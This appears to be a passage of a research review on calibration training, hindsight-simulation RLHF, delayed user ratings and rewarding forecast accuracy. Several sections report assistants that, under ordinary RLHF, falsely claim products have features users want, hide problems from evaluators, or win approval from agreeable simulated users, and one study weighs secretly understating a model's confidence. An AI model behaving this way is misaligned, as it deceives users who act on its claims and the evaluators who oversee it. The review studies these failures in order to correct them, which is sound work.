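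There is some evidence that short training can help with real forecasts. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more demanding version of the training, which took under 30 minutes, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and accuracy. The study was exploratory and relied on matching similar students, so it is weaker evidence than a large randomised trial.

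Just five practice questions can lower people's confidence if the answers are surprising enough. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) describes an experiment by Arkes and colleagues, who gave people five questions that looked easy but were hard. People who learned the answers were, if anything, slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who didn't were overconfident. The five questions don't measure anyone's calibration, because the researchers picked ones that most people would get wrong. An assistant that uses such questions should tell the user how it chose them and leave them out of her record.

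The difficulty of ordinary practice questions also matters, because people, like language models, tend to be overconfident on hard questions and can be underconfident on easy ones. If a quiz is much easier than the user's real decisions, her results could lead her to raise her confidence when she should lower it.

### Which kind of feedback helps

Researchers have compared outcome feedback with two other kinds. Calibration feedback summarises how people's confidence compares with their success rate over many cases. Cognitive feedback describes how the available cues relate to the result and how the person used them. For the seller, outcome feedback is the 540 sales, calibration feedback would be a chart of all his past forecasts, and cognitive feedback might be the observation that he bases his visitor estimates on his best month.

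Outcome feedback alone has a poor record. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) reports an experiment in which people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Simple outcome feedback had very little effect. Calibration feedback improved calibration, and all of the improvement came between the second and third sessions.

Stone and Opel compared calibration feedback with a form of cognitive feedback. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. One group then saw graphs of their own calibration, discussed them with an experimenter for a few minutes, and heard advice about avoiding extreme answers. Another group attended a 30-minute lecture on what distinguishes the periods. A third did an unrelated task. All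 three groups then judged 100 new slides. In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage correct, in points.

| Training | Hard slides: correct | Hard slides: overconfidence | Easy slides: correct | Easy slides: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 | 73% → 75% | 4 → −2 |
| Lecture | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 | 74% → 81% | 4 → 11 |
| Neither | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 | 75% → 79% | 5 → 2 |

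The lecture taught students to tell the periods apart, but their confidence grew at least as fast as their knowledge. Calibration feedback made students less overconfident without teaching them any art history. It worked mainly because they stopped answering 0% and 100%, and on the easy slides they ended up slightly underconfident. Compared with the untrained group, the fall in overconfidence was statistically significant only on the hard slides, and barely so.

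Research by Balzer and colleagues, which Stone and Opel summarise, helps to explain the lecture's effect. In tasks where people predict a quantity from several cues, most of the benefit of cognitive feedback came from information about the cues. Telling people about their own judgements, or how accurate they were, added nothing. But those experiments did not measure how sure people were, so they could not have detected an improvement in calibration.

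Calibration feedback doesn't always work either. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) asked people which of two urban areas had the larger population and how confident they were. One group learned whether each answer was right. Another also received a score for each answer, based on a rule designed to be easy to understand, and a summary of their overconfidence or underconfidence after each block of questions. In experiments with 610 and 871 people, neither group's calibration improved. These are by far the largest samples among the training studies here, so the result deserves considerable weight.

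The advice may explain the difference. Stone and Opel's students were told what to change and had to repeat it back, whereas someone who sees only a score may not know what to do about it. A human adviser doesn't seem to be essential, though. *Automated calibration training for forecasters* (Stone, Luu and colleagues, 2023) reports that automated individual feedback lowered people's confidence in their forecasts of baseball games and of a modified blackjack game. Overall calibration improved in the blackjack experiment, where the researchers had more control over the task.

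An assistant should therefore combine calibration feedback with cognitive feedback, and turn both into specific advice. Once the seller has enough results, the assistant might tell him that his 90% forecasts come true about 70% of the time, so he should write 70% when he feels 90% sure. It might also suggest that he start his visitor estimates from last year's figures, which would improve the knowledge behind his forecasts as well as the confidence he attaches to them. He can act on this second suggestion even with only five results, because he can check it against his shop's past visitor numbers.

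### An AI that taught people by understating its confidence

These methods all give the user information about her own results or about the task. A person might also learn calibration by seeing how confident an AI is in each case. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 novices recruited online. They judged how likely it was that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer.

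After seeing 40 examples, participants judged 100 cells and learned the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and, after each, saw an image classifier's prediction instead of the correct answer. They knew the classifier was about 94% accurate. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no help or feedback, and a better Brier score gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus. The researchers compared the first phase with the last.

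The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the same classifier's predictions in one of three forms. The first group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because its developers had trained it on human probability judgements. The second group saw recalibrated probabilities that matched its accuracy, and these were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than four-fifths of the cells. The third group saw only "blast" or "non-blast". The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between participants' stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, and how often those stated probabilities were on the right side of 50%.

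| What participants saw | Calibration gap, before → after | Correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Original, too cautious | 20.6 → 15.9 | 70.3% → 73.9% |
| Recalibrated | 20.8 → 21.6 | 69.2% → 72.2% |
| Category only | 21.4 → 21.5 | 67.3% → 69.9% |

Only the group that saw the badly calibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups.

Hegeman and colleagues described the improvement with a simple model, in which

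log-odds of a blast = α × (log-odds of the stated probability) + β.

If α is 1 and β is 0, people are perfectly calibrated. When α is below 1, their answers are too extreme. In the group that saw the cautious probabilities, α rose from 0.29 in the first phase to 0.55 in the last. If we ignore β, which was small, then when a typical participant said 90%, the real chance was about 65% in the first phase and 77% in the last, so participants had improved a lot but were still overconfident.

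Participants did not seem to learn which cells to be less sure about. To check, the researchers adjusted each person's answers to remove any general tendency to be too extreme, then measured how well the adjusted answers separated blasts from other cells. The separation improved very slightly, and no more in the groups that saw probabilities than in the group that saw none. Participants had apparently learned from the AI to be less confident overall. That check was exploratory and relied on comparing graphs, but the accuracy figures fit this explanation.

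The experiment was a single session of about an hour with one task and one classifier, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts or carries over to other topics. Still, the effect creates a dilemma for developers. If an assistant knows much more than the user, its honest confidence will often be close to 0% or 100%, so an overconfident user who watches it will see no example of suitable doubt. If the assistant understates its confidence, she may become better calibrated, but by learning from a false statement. She may also make worse decisions with the assistant in the meantime, because earlier research cited by Hegeman and colleagues found that people sometimes decide better with an AI that sounds more certain than it should.

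### Can an honest assistant do the same?

The researchers say that their result does not justify secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. They want the model's real probability to remain available, and any altered version to be labelled and used for a stated purpose. Participants learned to be less sure in general, which suggests that an assistant could openly tell them to be less sure.

An honest assistant might say that it puts a cell at 97%, and that beginners who say 90% on cells like this one are right only about 65% of the time. Both statements are true, but the first is about the assistant's confidence and the second is about the user's. The cautious display worked by using a statement about the assistant's confidence in place of one about the user's. The assistant doesn't need a long record of the user's own answers to give this warning, because the three groups started out almost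 equally overconfident. An average for beginners would have been a reasonable guide for most of them, and the assistant could replace it with the user's own figure after about 100 cells.

Stone and Opel's students received open correction of this kind, and it had a similar effect. They gave fewer extreme answers but were no better at telling the periods apart. Martin and Mandel's participants also received open feedback that they were overconfident, but it did not help. The three experiments used different tasks and measures, so they can't show whether open correction works as well as the cautious display.

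A direct test would add two groups to the blood cell experiment. One would see the recalibrated probabilities with the open warning. The other would see the cautious probabilities, labelled as the confidence that suits a beginner, with the model's real figure next to them. The researchers would retest everyone some weeks later. If either group improved as much as the original one, developers would have no reason to misstate the assistant's confidence.

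It is possible that neither group would. People may have lowered their confidence because they believed that even a very good model was unsure, and a label would remove that belief. In that case developers would face a trade-off, but secrecy would still be a poor choice. A user shown 70% when the model's real figure is 97% may overrule it and miss a cancer. The same display would make an underconfident user even less confident. And once users learn that the assistant alters its numbers for their own good, they can no longer take any of its forecasts at face value, including the ones they use to check their own.

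The dilemma hardly arises for many everyday questions, because it depends on the assistant being right nearly all the time, and no assistant can be 97% sure how many lunch boxes a small shop will sell. When the seller first said 85%, the assistant's honest estimate was 45%, which already gave him an example of suitable doubt. Language models are often overconfident too, so calibrating the assistant properly will usually make it sound less certain on such questions. This makes it both more honest and a better example for the user.

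## Training on ratings given after the outcome is known

A developer could also use results like the lunch box seller's to train the assistant. Suppose another seller described the same plan to an ordinary assistant, which told him that 1,000 lunch boxes would sell easily. He might have given that answer five stars in March, but only two in October, after losing $2,720. The October score is a hindsight rating, a rating given to an answer after the user has seen its consequences or a simulation of them.

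Training on ratings given in October would stop rewarding advice that only sounds good. But the developer would have to wait seven months for each rating, and thousands of people would have to act on bad advice before the assistant could be trained not to give it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed simulating the consequences instead, in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation.

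### How hindsight simulation works

Liang and colleagues developed the method mainly in an imaginary online shop. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, for example, and would like to pay as little as possible. The shop sells three televisions. The assistant can see a table of their prices and features, but the customer has to ask about the features. Training then takes four steps:

1. The assistant answers the customer's questions and makes a recommendation.
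2. A language model playing the customer thinks about the conversation and buys one of the televisions or nothing.
3. A world model, which predicts what happens next, produces the result. The television arrives, say, and is not 8K.
4. An evaluator, who knows both the conversation and the result, judges the service.

The evaluator compares visits to two shops and picks the better one, and the developer trains on these choices as in ordinary RLHF. Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so the evaluator judges the service before anyone has switched on the television. A single large model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer, the world and the evaluator. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task.

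To see whether customers were really better off, Liang and colleagues gave each visit a utility score. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores

lowest price of any suitable item / price paid.

If two of the televisions are 8K and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 1,438 / 1,860, or 0.77.

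### Why a poor simulation can still help

The theory compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let z be the customer's state of mind when the conversation ends, including what she believes about the televisions. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as "this television is 8K". U(s, z) is the utility she can expect if the world is in state s and she acts on state of mind z. Then

foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from her own beliefs, b(s | z)

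hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the world model's beliefs, P(s | w)

where w is the information the world model has. The customer's state of mind appears inside U in both definitions, because the conversation affects what she buys. Only in the foresight value does it also affect how likely a good result seems.

Suppose only one television in the shop might be 8K. Its listing doesn't give the resolution, and the real chance is 10%. The assistant says the television is 8K, and the customer becomes 90% sure and buys it. The foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the assistant had admitted it didn't know, she would have bought nothing, for a value of 0. An evaluator who shares her beliefs therefore prefers the false claim. A world model that uses the real chance gives the purchase a hindsight value of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so admitting ignorance scores higher.

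The world model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it put the chance of 8K at 30% instead of 10%, the false claim would score −0.4, which is still worse than 0. But if its estimate relied on the assistant's claim, it would also put the chance at 90%, and the false claim would earn 0.8 again. Developers can prevent this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

The assistant can benefit from the world model's errors even though, as Liang and colleagues conclude, it has no incentive to distort them, since nothing it tells the customer can change them. If the world model put the chance that the television had 8K at 70%, buying it would score 0.4, and training would favour whatever persuaded customers to buy it. Similarly, a world model that was too optimistic about Sunday trading would lead training to reward an assistant for encouraging café owners to open.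 The evaluator also still reads the conversation, so a pleasant manner may still raise the assistant's rating.

### What happened in the shop

Ordinary training made the simulated customers happy but left them worse off. With one small model, Llama-2-7B, and the standard algorithm, the average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71, which is worse than if the customers had bought nothing. With hindsight training, the average rating was 0.41 and utility was 0.18.

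Liang and colleagues then replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the assistant's own model, which was a tenth of the size and simulated results less accurately. Utility was still 0.12. This supports the claim that a poor simulation can help, at least when the errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

They also tested two versions of a slightly newer model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. They drew ten shopping scenarios at random and gave each to 20 participants, half of whom used the assistant with ordinary training and half the one with hindsight training. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, and they read answers that the researchers had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or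 return the item.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The assistant with hindsight training served people far better than the one with ordinary training, but the first ratings did not reflect this difference. For the assistant with ordinary training, first ratings were not significantly correlated with utility.

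Honesty also barely lowered approval here, whereas Naveed and Fain's participants rated the frank persona clearly lower. Those participants were discussing their political opinions, and people may mind a correction less when it is about a television.

The difference in utility is large, but the task was very easy to judge. Each participant had one stated requirement, the answer came within minutes, and nobody spent their own money. People who bought nothing received no further information, so the study couldn't measure regret about missing a good television. Because the answers were prepared, the study tested ten shopping problems rather than 200 separate conversations, although the advantage was consistent across scenarios. Both models are tiny and old by late-2026 standards, and a newer assistant might not make such crude false claims.

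Simulated tests with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses gave similar results. The shop training also carried over to some general tests. On one set, the average score for avoiding made-up information was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.50 after hindsight training. Sycophancy improved much less, with the measure of how far answers shifted to suit a user's preferences falling from 68.5% to 66.7%.

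### Does the assistant know better?

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, examined the damage from ordinary training more closely. When a product's listing did not mention the feature a customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed the product had it 20.9% of the time before this training and 84.5% afterwards. When the listing showed that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

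The researchers also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to measure what it treated as likely. Training seems to have changed the model's claims much more than its beliefs. This study uses the models from the first study, so it isn't an independent replication, and it tests the effect of ordinary training, not whether hindsight simulation corrects that effect. But it helps explain why a weak world model was enough. If an assistant already has the right information and has learned not to report it, a simulation based on that information can restore the reward for honesty.

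Such a simulation can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of three models on 1,590 decisions. Showing a model what would really happen after each possible action raised its accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points. Letting it predict those results itself changed its accuracy by −1.2 to +0.1 points. The predictions mostly repeated what the model already believed about each option.

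The television shop's product table contained everything the assistant needed, but no such table exists for Sunday trading in a particular street. If the assistant wrongly believes that most cafés profit from opening on Sundays, the café owners it simulates will profit too, and training won't correct the mistake unless it uses real takings.

### When the simulated people are unlike real ones

Hindsight simulation also depends on a model to simulate what the user does and how they feel about it. Liang and colleagues tested theirs on ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people. The model's shop preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging, but a true agreement rate of only 74% would still produce that result about one time in twenty.

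People asking about their careers or marriages are probably harder to imitate than television buyers. Even customers with simple service requests can be hard to imitate. *OdysSim* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones on 165 retail and airline tasks. Some leading assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were among the worst at behaving like real customers, perhaps because developers have trained them to be helpful and agreeable.

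*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes the risk that overly agreeable simulated users will accept an assistant's errors, so that it learns to win their approval instead of solving their problems. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), researchers trained an agent with a simulated user whose replies varied very little. The agent kept scoring well with that user, but its performance with a different simulated user rose and then fell. More varied simulated users reduced the problem.

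Developers can also train a model to imitate users. *MIMESIS* (2026) presents one that learned from human conversations and practised 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with this model as the user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, when tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulated users. But all nine were language models, so the result doesn't establish that the agents would serve people better.

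Longer simulations are harder still because the effects of a career change, unlike a television's resolution, depend on months of later decisions. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) links a simulated person's actions to delayed consequences at work and at home. In one 60-day simulation, it produced more meaningful chains of events, as judged by the researchers' evaluator, and fewer near-repeats than four simpler methods. A plausible simulation may not be accurate, so a developer would still need to compare the simulated outcomes with what happened to real people after similar advice.

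### Asking real users again

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built BITE, a browser extension that collects two sets of ratings for the same conversation (*Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, 2026). A developer might collect hindsight ratings from real users this way, though the researchers haven't used the ratings to train a model.

When a user discusses one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, BITE asks for ratings of qualities including accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness. It then searches the user's Gmail for a related email. If it finds one, it shows the original question and answer and asks whether the conversation influenced the user's decision and whether they would now change their ratings.

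The sites a user visits between the two ratings could help explain why her rating changed, but they are also private. BITE keeps a record of them on her computer. At the second rating, it shows her the period between the conversation and the email and requests permission for the researchers to see her browsing from then. She can refuse each time, and she can also ignore the requests for ratings. She therefore decides after she knows what the record contains, instead of giving permission for everything at the start. A user might share her search for a hotel but not for a divorce lawyer. Most participants were comfortable with this arrangement, though three wanted more control, such as approving individual pages.

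Eight people used BITE for two weeks, and it recorded 182 conversations. Participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first. They changed their trust rating in 40 cases, lowering it in 32, and their accuracy rating in 23, lowering it in 20. One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently repeated it in an email to colleagues, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another raised an accuracy rating after consulting several research papers.

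These figures show that people do change their minds, but they are weak evidence of a general pattern. The fall in trust was barely significant, with a p-value of 0.045, and none of the other four qualities in that analysis changed significantly. If nothing had really changed, five independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 23% of the time. The 71 pairs of ratings also came from only eight people, and more than two-thirds of the recorded conversations were about homework.

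The study also cannot separate the effect of seeing consequences from the effect of reconsidering the conversation. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight bias may explain some of the changes in ratings. Being asked repeatedly for ratings may explain others, since one participant said it had made her more sceptical of the assistant's praise. To find out, researchers could ask for second ratings of randomly chosen conversations after the same delay, whether or not a related email had arrived.

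### Why a matching email proves little

BITE classifies an email as related to a conversation if the two concern the same topic and share enough words. It measures this overlap by dividing the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either, and requests a second rating if the result is above 0.5.

If a user asks for hotels in Lisbon, a newsletter she later receives about hotels there might match the conversation even if she never booked anything. A hotel's confirmation email might match even if she had chosen the hotel before the conversation. BITE can also miss a booking that did follow from the advice. If the conversation contains 300 distinct words and the confirmation only 80, the overlap can't exceed 80 / 300, or 0.27, even if every word in the confirmation also appears in the conversation.

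Gebreegziabher and colleagues use the email only as a cue to ask for another rating, not as evidence that the user acted or that the advice caused anything. Asking the user whether the conversation influenced her helps a little, but she can't know what she would have done without it. Only a randomised comparison, like the one with the café owners, could measure the effect of the advice.

Training on hindsight ratings from real users has the same difficulty. A simulated customer can visit two shops and say which was better, but a real user follows one piece of advice and never learns how the other would have turned out. The developer therefore has to compare ratings from different people, who vary in their luck and in how generously they rate. If ratings varied as much as the second ratings in the shopping study, detecting a difference of 0.2 points between two versions would take about 700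 replies per version. At BITE's rate of 71 replies from 182 conversations, that would require about 1,800 conversations per version.

### Users who never find out

Even a user who always replies can only report what she has discovered. Liang and colleagues give an example in which hindsight training failed. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, priced at $950 and $770. The assistant said that the $950 model was the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. The racks adjusted as promised, so she had no reason she knew of to complain, but the utility score was only 770 / 950, or 0.81.

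The researchers had used what they call partial hindsight, in which the evaluator learns only about the item the customer bought. They also tested oracle hindsight, in which the evaluator learns about every item and so would have seen that the assistant had cost the customer $180. One advantage of simulation over asking real users is that a developer can show the evaluator facts that a customer would never come across. This works only if somebody has those facts, and nobody has complete information about, for example, the jobs that a user did not take.

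*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that RLHF can produce deception when evaluators can't observe everything. An assistant then benefits from hiding a problem as well as from solving it, because the evaluator sees nothing wrong in either case. Delaying the rating helps only if the problem comes to light in the meantime. It does little for users who hold false beliefs that no later event contradicts, and Sharma and colleagues found that approval was above average in conversations where users had adopted such beliefs. For these users, developers need to check the assistant's claims directly, using product tables, public records or experts.

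### Missing replies

Most users never rate an answer. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) note in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that ratings often cover less than a few per cent of conversations, and that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave one. They cite a working system in which 34% of ratings were positive, but the corrected estimate was that 83% of answers were good.

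For example, suppose 800 of an assistant's 1,000 users are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the others reply, the developer receives eight good ratings and 20 bad ones, so only 29% are good. A much worse assistant, with only 200 satisfied users out of 1,000, would get the same ratings if 4% of the satisfied users and 2.5% of the others replied, so the developer can't tell from the ratings alone which assistant it has.

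Morandi and Viswanathan's correction groups conversations by topic and estimates reply rates within each group. In tests with simulated feedback, the plain average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points and the corrected average by 4 to 13. But the correction needed rough prior information about how often people leave good and bad ratings, and without it the estimates were wrong by 22 to 33 points.

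Second ratings could be biased in either direction, because a bad result may make some users keen to complain and others reluctant to reply. A developer could reduce this bias by choosing a small random sample of conversations in advance and paying those users to return. The high return rate in the UK advice trial suggests that this can work, and Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between versions of the assistant. Users could still decline to join, but 500 replies from such a sample would be more informative than many thousands from whoever happened to click.

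Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that companies offer an optional assistant mode designed for users' long-term well-being, with follow-ups days or weeks later. They consider the objection that the follow-ups would be sparse, biased and a threat to privacy. They agree that measurement is difficult, but reply that companies already train on engagement and other quick signals, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. They would collect as little information as possible, only from people who opt in, and use it to evaluate assistants before using it to train them. Evaluating first makes sense because several hundred good replies can reveal a difference between two versions, while Liang and colleagues used 11,000 comparisons to train an assistant for a single simple task. However, people who choose such a mode may welcome blunt advice more than other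 users do.

### Long waits

A developer also has to decide how long to wait before asking. Liang and colleagues show how much a rating can miss if it comes too early. Suppose each month's utility lies between r_min and r_max, and each month counts γ times as much as the one before. When an evaluator compares two assistants after N months, the months still to come can change the difference in total utility by at most

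γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 and monthly utility lies between 0 and 1, the most anyone can gain over a lifetime is about 10. In the worst case, an evaluator who judges immediately is wrong by 9, one who waits a year by 2.5, and one who waits three years by 0.2. A television buyer knows nearly everything about the outcome within a day, but a two-day follow-up like BITE's would reveal little about a career change.

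By the time a three-year rating arrived, the developer would have replaced the assistant several times. The user would also have had hundreds of other conversations, and nobody could easily tell which of them had helped. Anderson and colleagues suggest training another model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will eventually turn out for the user. After each message, the assistant can then receive a reward equal to the change in the prediction.

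Suppose the predicted chance that a user will be glad of her decision starts at 40%, rises to 55% after the assistant's first message and falls to 50% after its second. The messages earn +0.15 and −0.05. When the real result arrives, the developer replaces the last prediction of 0.50 with 1 if she is glad or 0 if she is not. The rewards then add up to

0.15 − 0.05 + (result − 0.50) = result − 0.40.

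The predictor made its 40% estimate before the assistant had said anything, so the assistant's total reward depends only on the result. The predictions deliver some of the reward earlier without changing which advice earns the most. But if the result never arrives, the final correction never happens, and the assistant keeps whatever reward it gained by raising the predictor's estimate. It would then be learning to win approval from a judge who hasn't seen the consequences, as in ordinary RLHF.

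## Training on the accuracy of forecasts

A developer can avoid some of these long waits by rewarding accurate forecasts instead of good results in users' lives. Thousands of questions already have answers or will have them within weeks. The developer can ask a model those questions, score every forecast, and hope that the skill carries over to the user's own question. The scored forecasts can come from the model or from people who have read the assistant's text.

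### Scoring the reader's forecasts

Band and colleagues call a text calibrated if its readers can make calibrated forecasts from it, and they were the first to turn that definition into a reward for long answers. They represent the reader by a function, f(x, z), which takes a question x and the assistant's text z and returns a probability for each possible answer. If the text is a page about the market for lunch boxes and the question is whether the seller will sell 625, the function might return 70% for yes and 30% for no. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer, y:

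reward = ln f(x, z)_y.

This logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but higher is better and the best possible value is 0. Suppose the real chance of a yes is 70%. A text that leaves the reader 99% sure earns −0.01 if the answer is yes and −4.61 if it is no, so on average it earns

0.7 × ln 0.99 + 0.3 × ln 0.01 ≈ −1.39.

A text that leaves her 70% sure earns

0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61.

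A reader who knows nothing and says 50% would score −0.69, so the overconfident text is worse than no text at all.

The first of two training stages taught Llama 2 7B to express doubt. Band and colleagues turned trivia questions into requests for a paragraph and sampled eight paragraphs for each request. A stronger model, Claude 2, merged the eight into one and gave each claim a confidence based on how many of the eight included it. If six paragraphs named one author and two named another, the merged paragraph might give them 75% and 25%. Llama 2 7B learned to write such paragraphs directly from 10,000 examples.

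In the second stage, the model wrote a paragraph, a reader used it to answer the original trivia question, and the reader's log score became the reward. People could not have read enough paragraphs, so the researchers trained a surrogate reader to imitate Claude's forecasts. One part of this surrogate listed the answers that a paragraph mentioned, and another gave each answer a probability. The researchers also penalised probabilities that did not add up to 1, because otherwise the model might have earned high scores with paragraphs that made every answer look likely.

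The table compares the result with the same base model trained only to get answers right. The gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between readers' confidence and how often they were correct.

| Test | Trained for accuracy: correct | Gap | Trained on readers' forecasts: correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, human readers | 60% | 40 | 60% | 12 |
| Trivia, simulated reader | 63% | 37 | 65% | 11 |
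| Quiz show questions, simulated | 64% | 36 | 66% | 9 |
| Science exams, simulated | 56% | 44 | 57% | 21 |
| Biomedical questions, simulated | 38% | 62 | 39% | 34 |
| Claims in biographies, simulated | 40% | 60 | 47% | 27 |

The improvement carried over to subjects the model had never trained on, but a gap of 34 points on biomedical questions is still very large. Band and colleagues also attribute the extra accuracy in biographies to vaguer claims. For example, one biography stated with certainty that a Formula One designer had had a profound impact on the sport's cars, a claim that is hard to get wrong but not very useful.

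The comparison also exaggerates the reward's effect. The model trained for accuracy hardly ever expressed doubt, so its readers were in effect always 100% sure, and its gap is the share of answers it got wrong. The model from the end of the first stage is a fairer comparison because it also stated its confidence. Its gap was 16 points with human readers, and the second stage reduced this to 12, with overlapping confidence intervals. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first stage, which taught the model to report how consistent its own answers were.

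The human readers were unusual too. The researchers tested 117 candidates, chose 15, and later dropped five whose judgements no longer agreed well with Claude's. They told the readers to take each paragraph literally and ignore anything they already knew. Even after this selection, the readers' confidence and Claude's correlated at only about 0.63 on paragraphs from the final model. The experiment shows that careful, literal readers can benefit from such texts, but someone skimming an answer on a phone may not.

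Later work has largely dropped the reader from the reward. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that rewarding only right answers treats a confident error and a cautious guess alike, so it can worsen calibration while accuracy improves. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) sets out one remedy, which is to have the model state its confidence with its answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a scoring-rule penalty on the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the penalty is the Brier score. Stating 30% earns 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 on average, and stating 95% earns 0.30 − 0.63 = −0.33. Without the penalty, both would earn 0.30.

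*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead describes a method that rewrites a finished answer with hedging phrases that match a calibrated estimate of its confidence. A group of language models then rates how confident the new wording sounds. Neither method measures what a person believes after reading the answer.

### Scoring the model's own forecasts

Trivia questions have settled answers, so a model's doubt about them reflects only what it doesn't know. The answer to the seller's question also depends on luck. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions of that kind. They took 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. A typical one was whether Apple would launch a particular phone on 19 February. For each question, they picked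 a random date before it closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. A second experiment added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles.

The model trained on the questions in date order, seeing each only once because repeated passes tended to make it memorise outcomes, which doesn't help with forecasting. For the same reason, every test forecast came after the last training question had been settled. On 1,265 test questions, the original model's Brier score was 0.215 and the trained model's was 0.190, compared with 0.202 for o1, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and 0.151 for market prices. The trained model closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market, though part of the improvement came from combining seven forecasts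 per question.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that the forecasting company Mantic applied the method to a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Mantic trained it on about 10,000 questions, also with a Brier reward, after AI agents had researched each one. On a scale where always predicting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's score on questions from a 2025 tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally better than the best general models in the comparison. Without the research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added three points instead of seven, so a model needs good information before it can learn much from results.

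Mantic's test has a weakness that Turtel and colleagues avoided. The training questions ran until December 2025, but the test questions came from April to June of that year. Training on later events may therefore have given the model information about the test outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* is skeptical of claims of human-level forecasting that rest on questions with known answers, because information about the future easily leaks into such tests.

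In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search a news archive, read articles and forecast the same event on several dates, using only articles published by each date. On 230 later events, many with more than two possible outcomes, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on the scale from 0 to 2. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771.

Ye and colleagues tested whether training had made the model better at finding evidence or at turning evidence into probabilities. They saved the articles the model found before and after training, then had several models forecast from each set. Using the articles found after training improved scores by 0.011 to 0.016. When both models had the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from judging the evidence better. The trained model also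 did better with no articles, so some of the gain came from a better general sense of how likely things are.

### When training makes a model overconfident

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts on average, but a training algorithm can undermine this incentive. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model answer the same question several times and favours the answers that score above the group's average. In its standard form, it also divides each answer's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

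Take an event with an 80% chance, and suppose the model answers 75% once and 85% once. If the event happens, the bolder answer's Brier score is better by 0.04. If it doesn't, the bolder answer's score is worse by 0.16. On average the difference is

0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.16 = 0,

which is right, because both answers are five points from the truth. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the lead equally large in both cases, namely two standard deviations. The bolder answer then gains 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 on average, and training pushes the model towards certainty.

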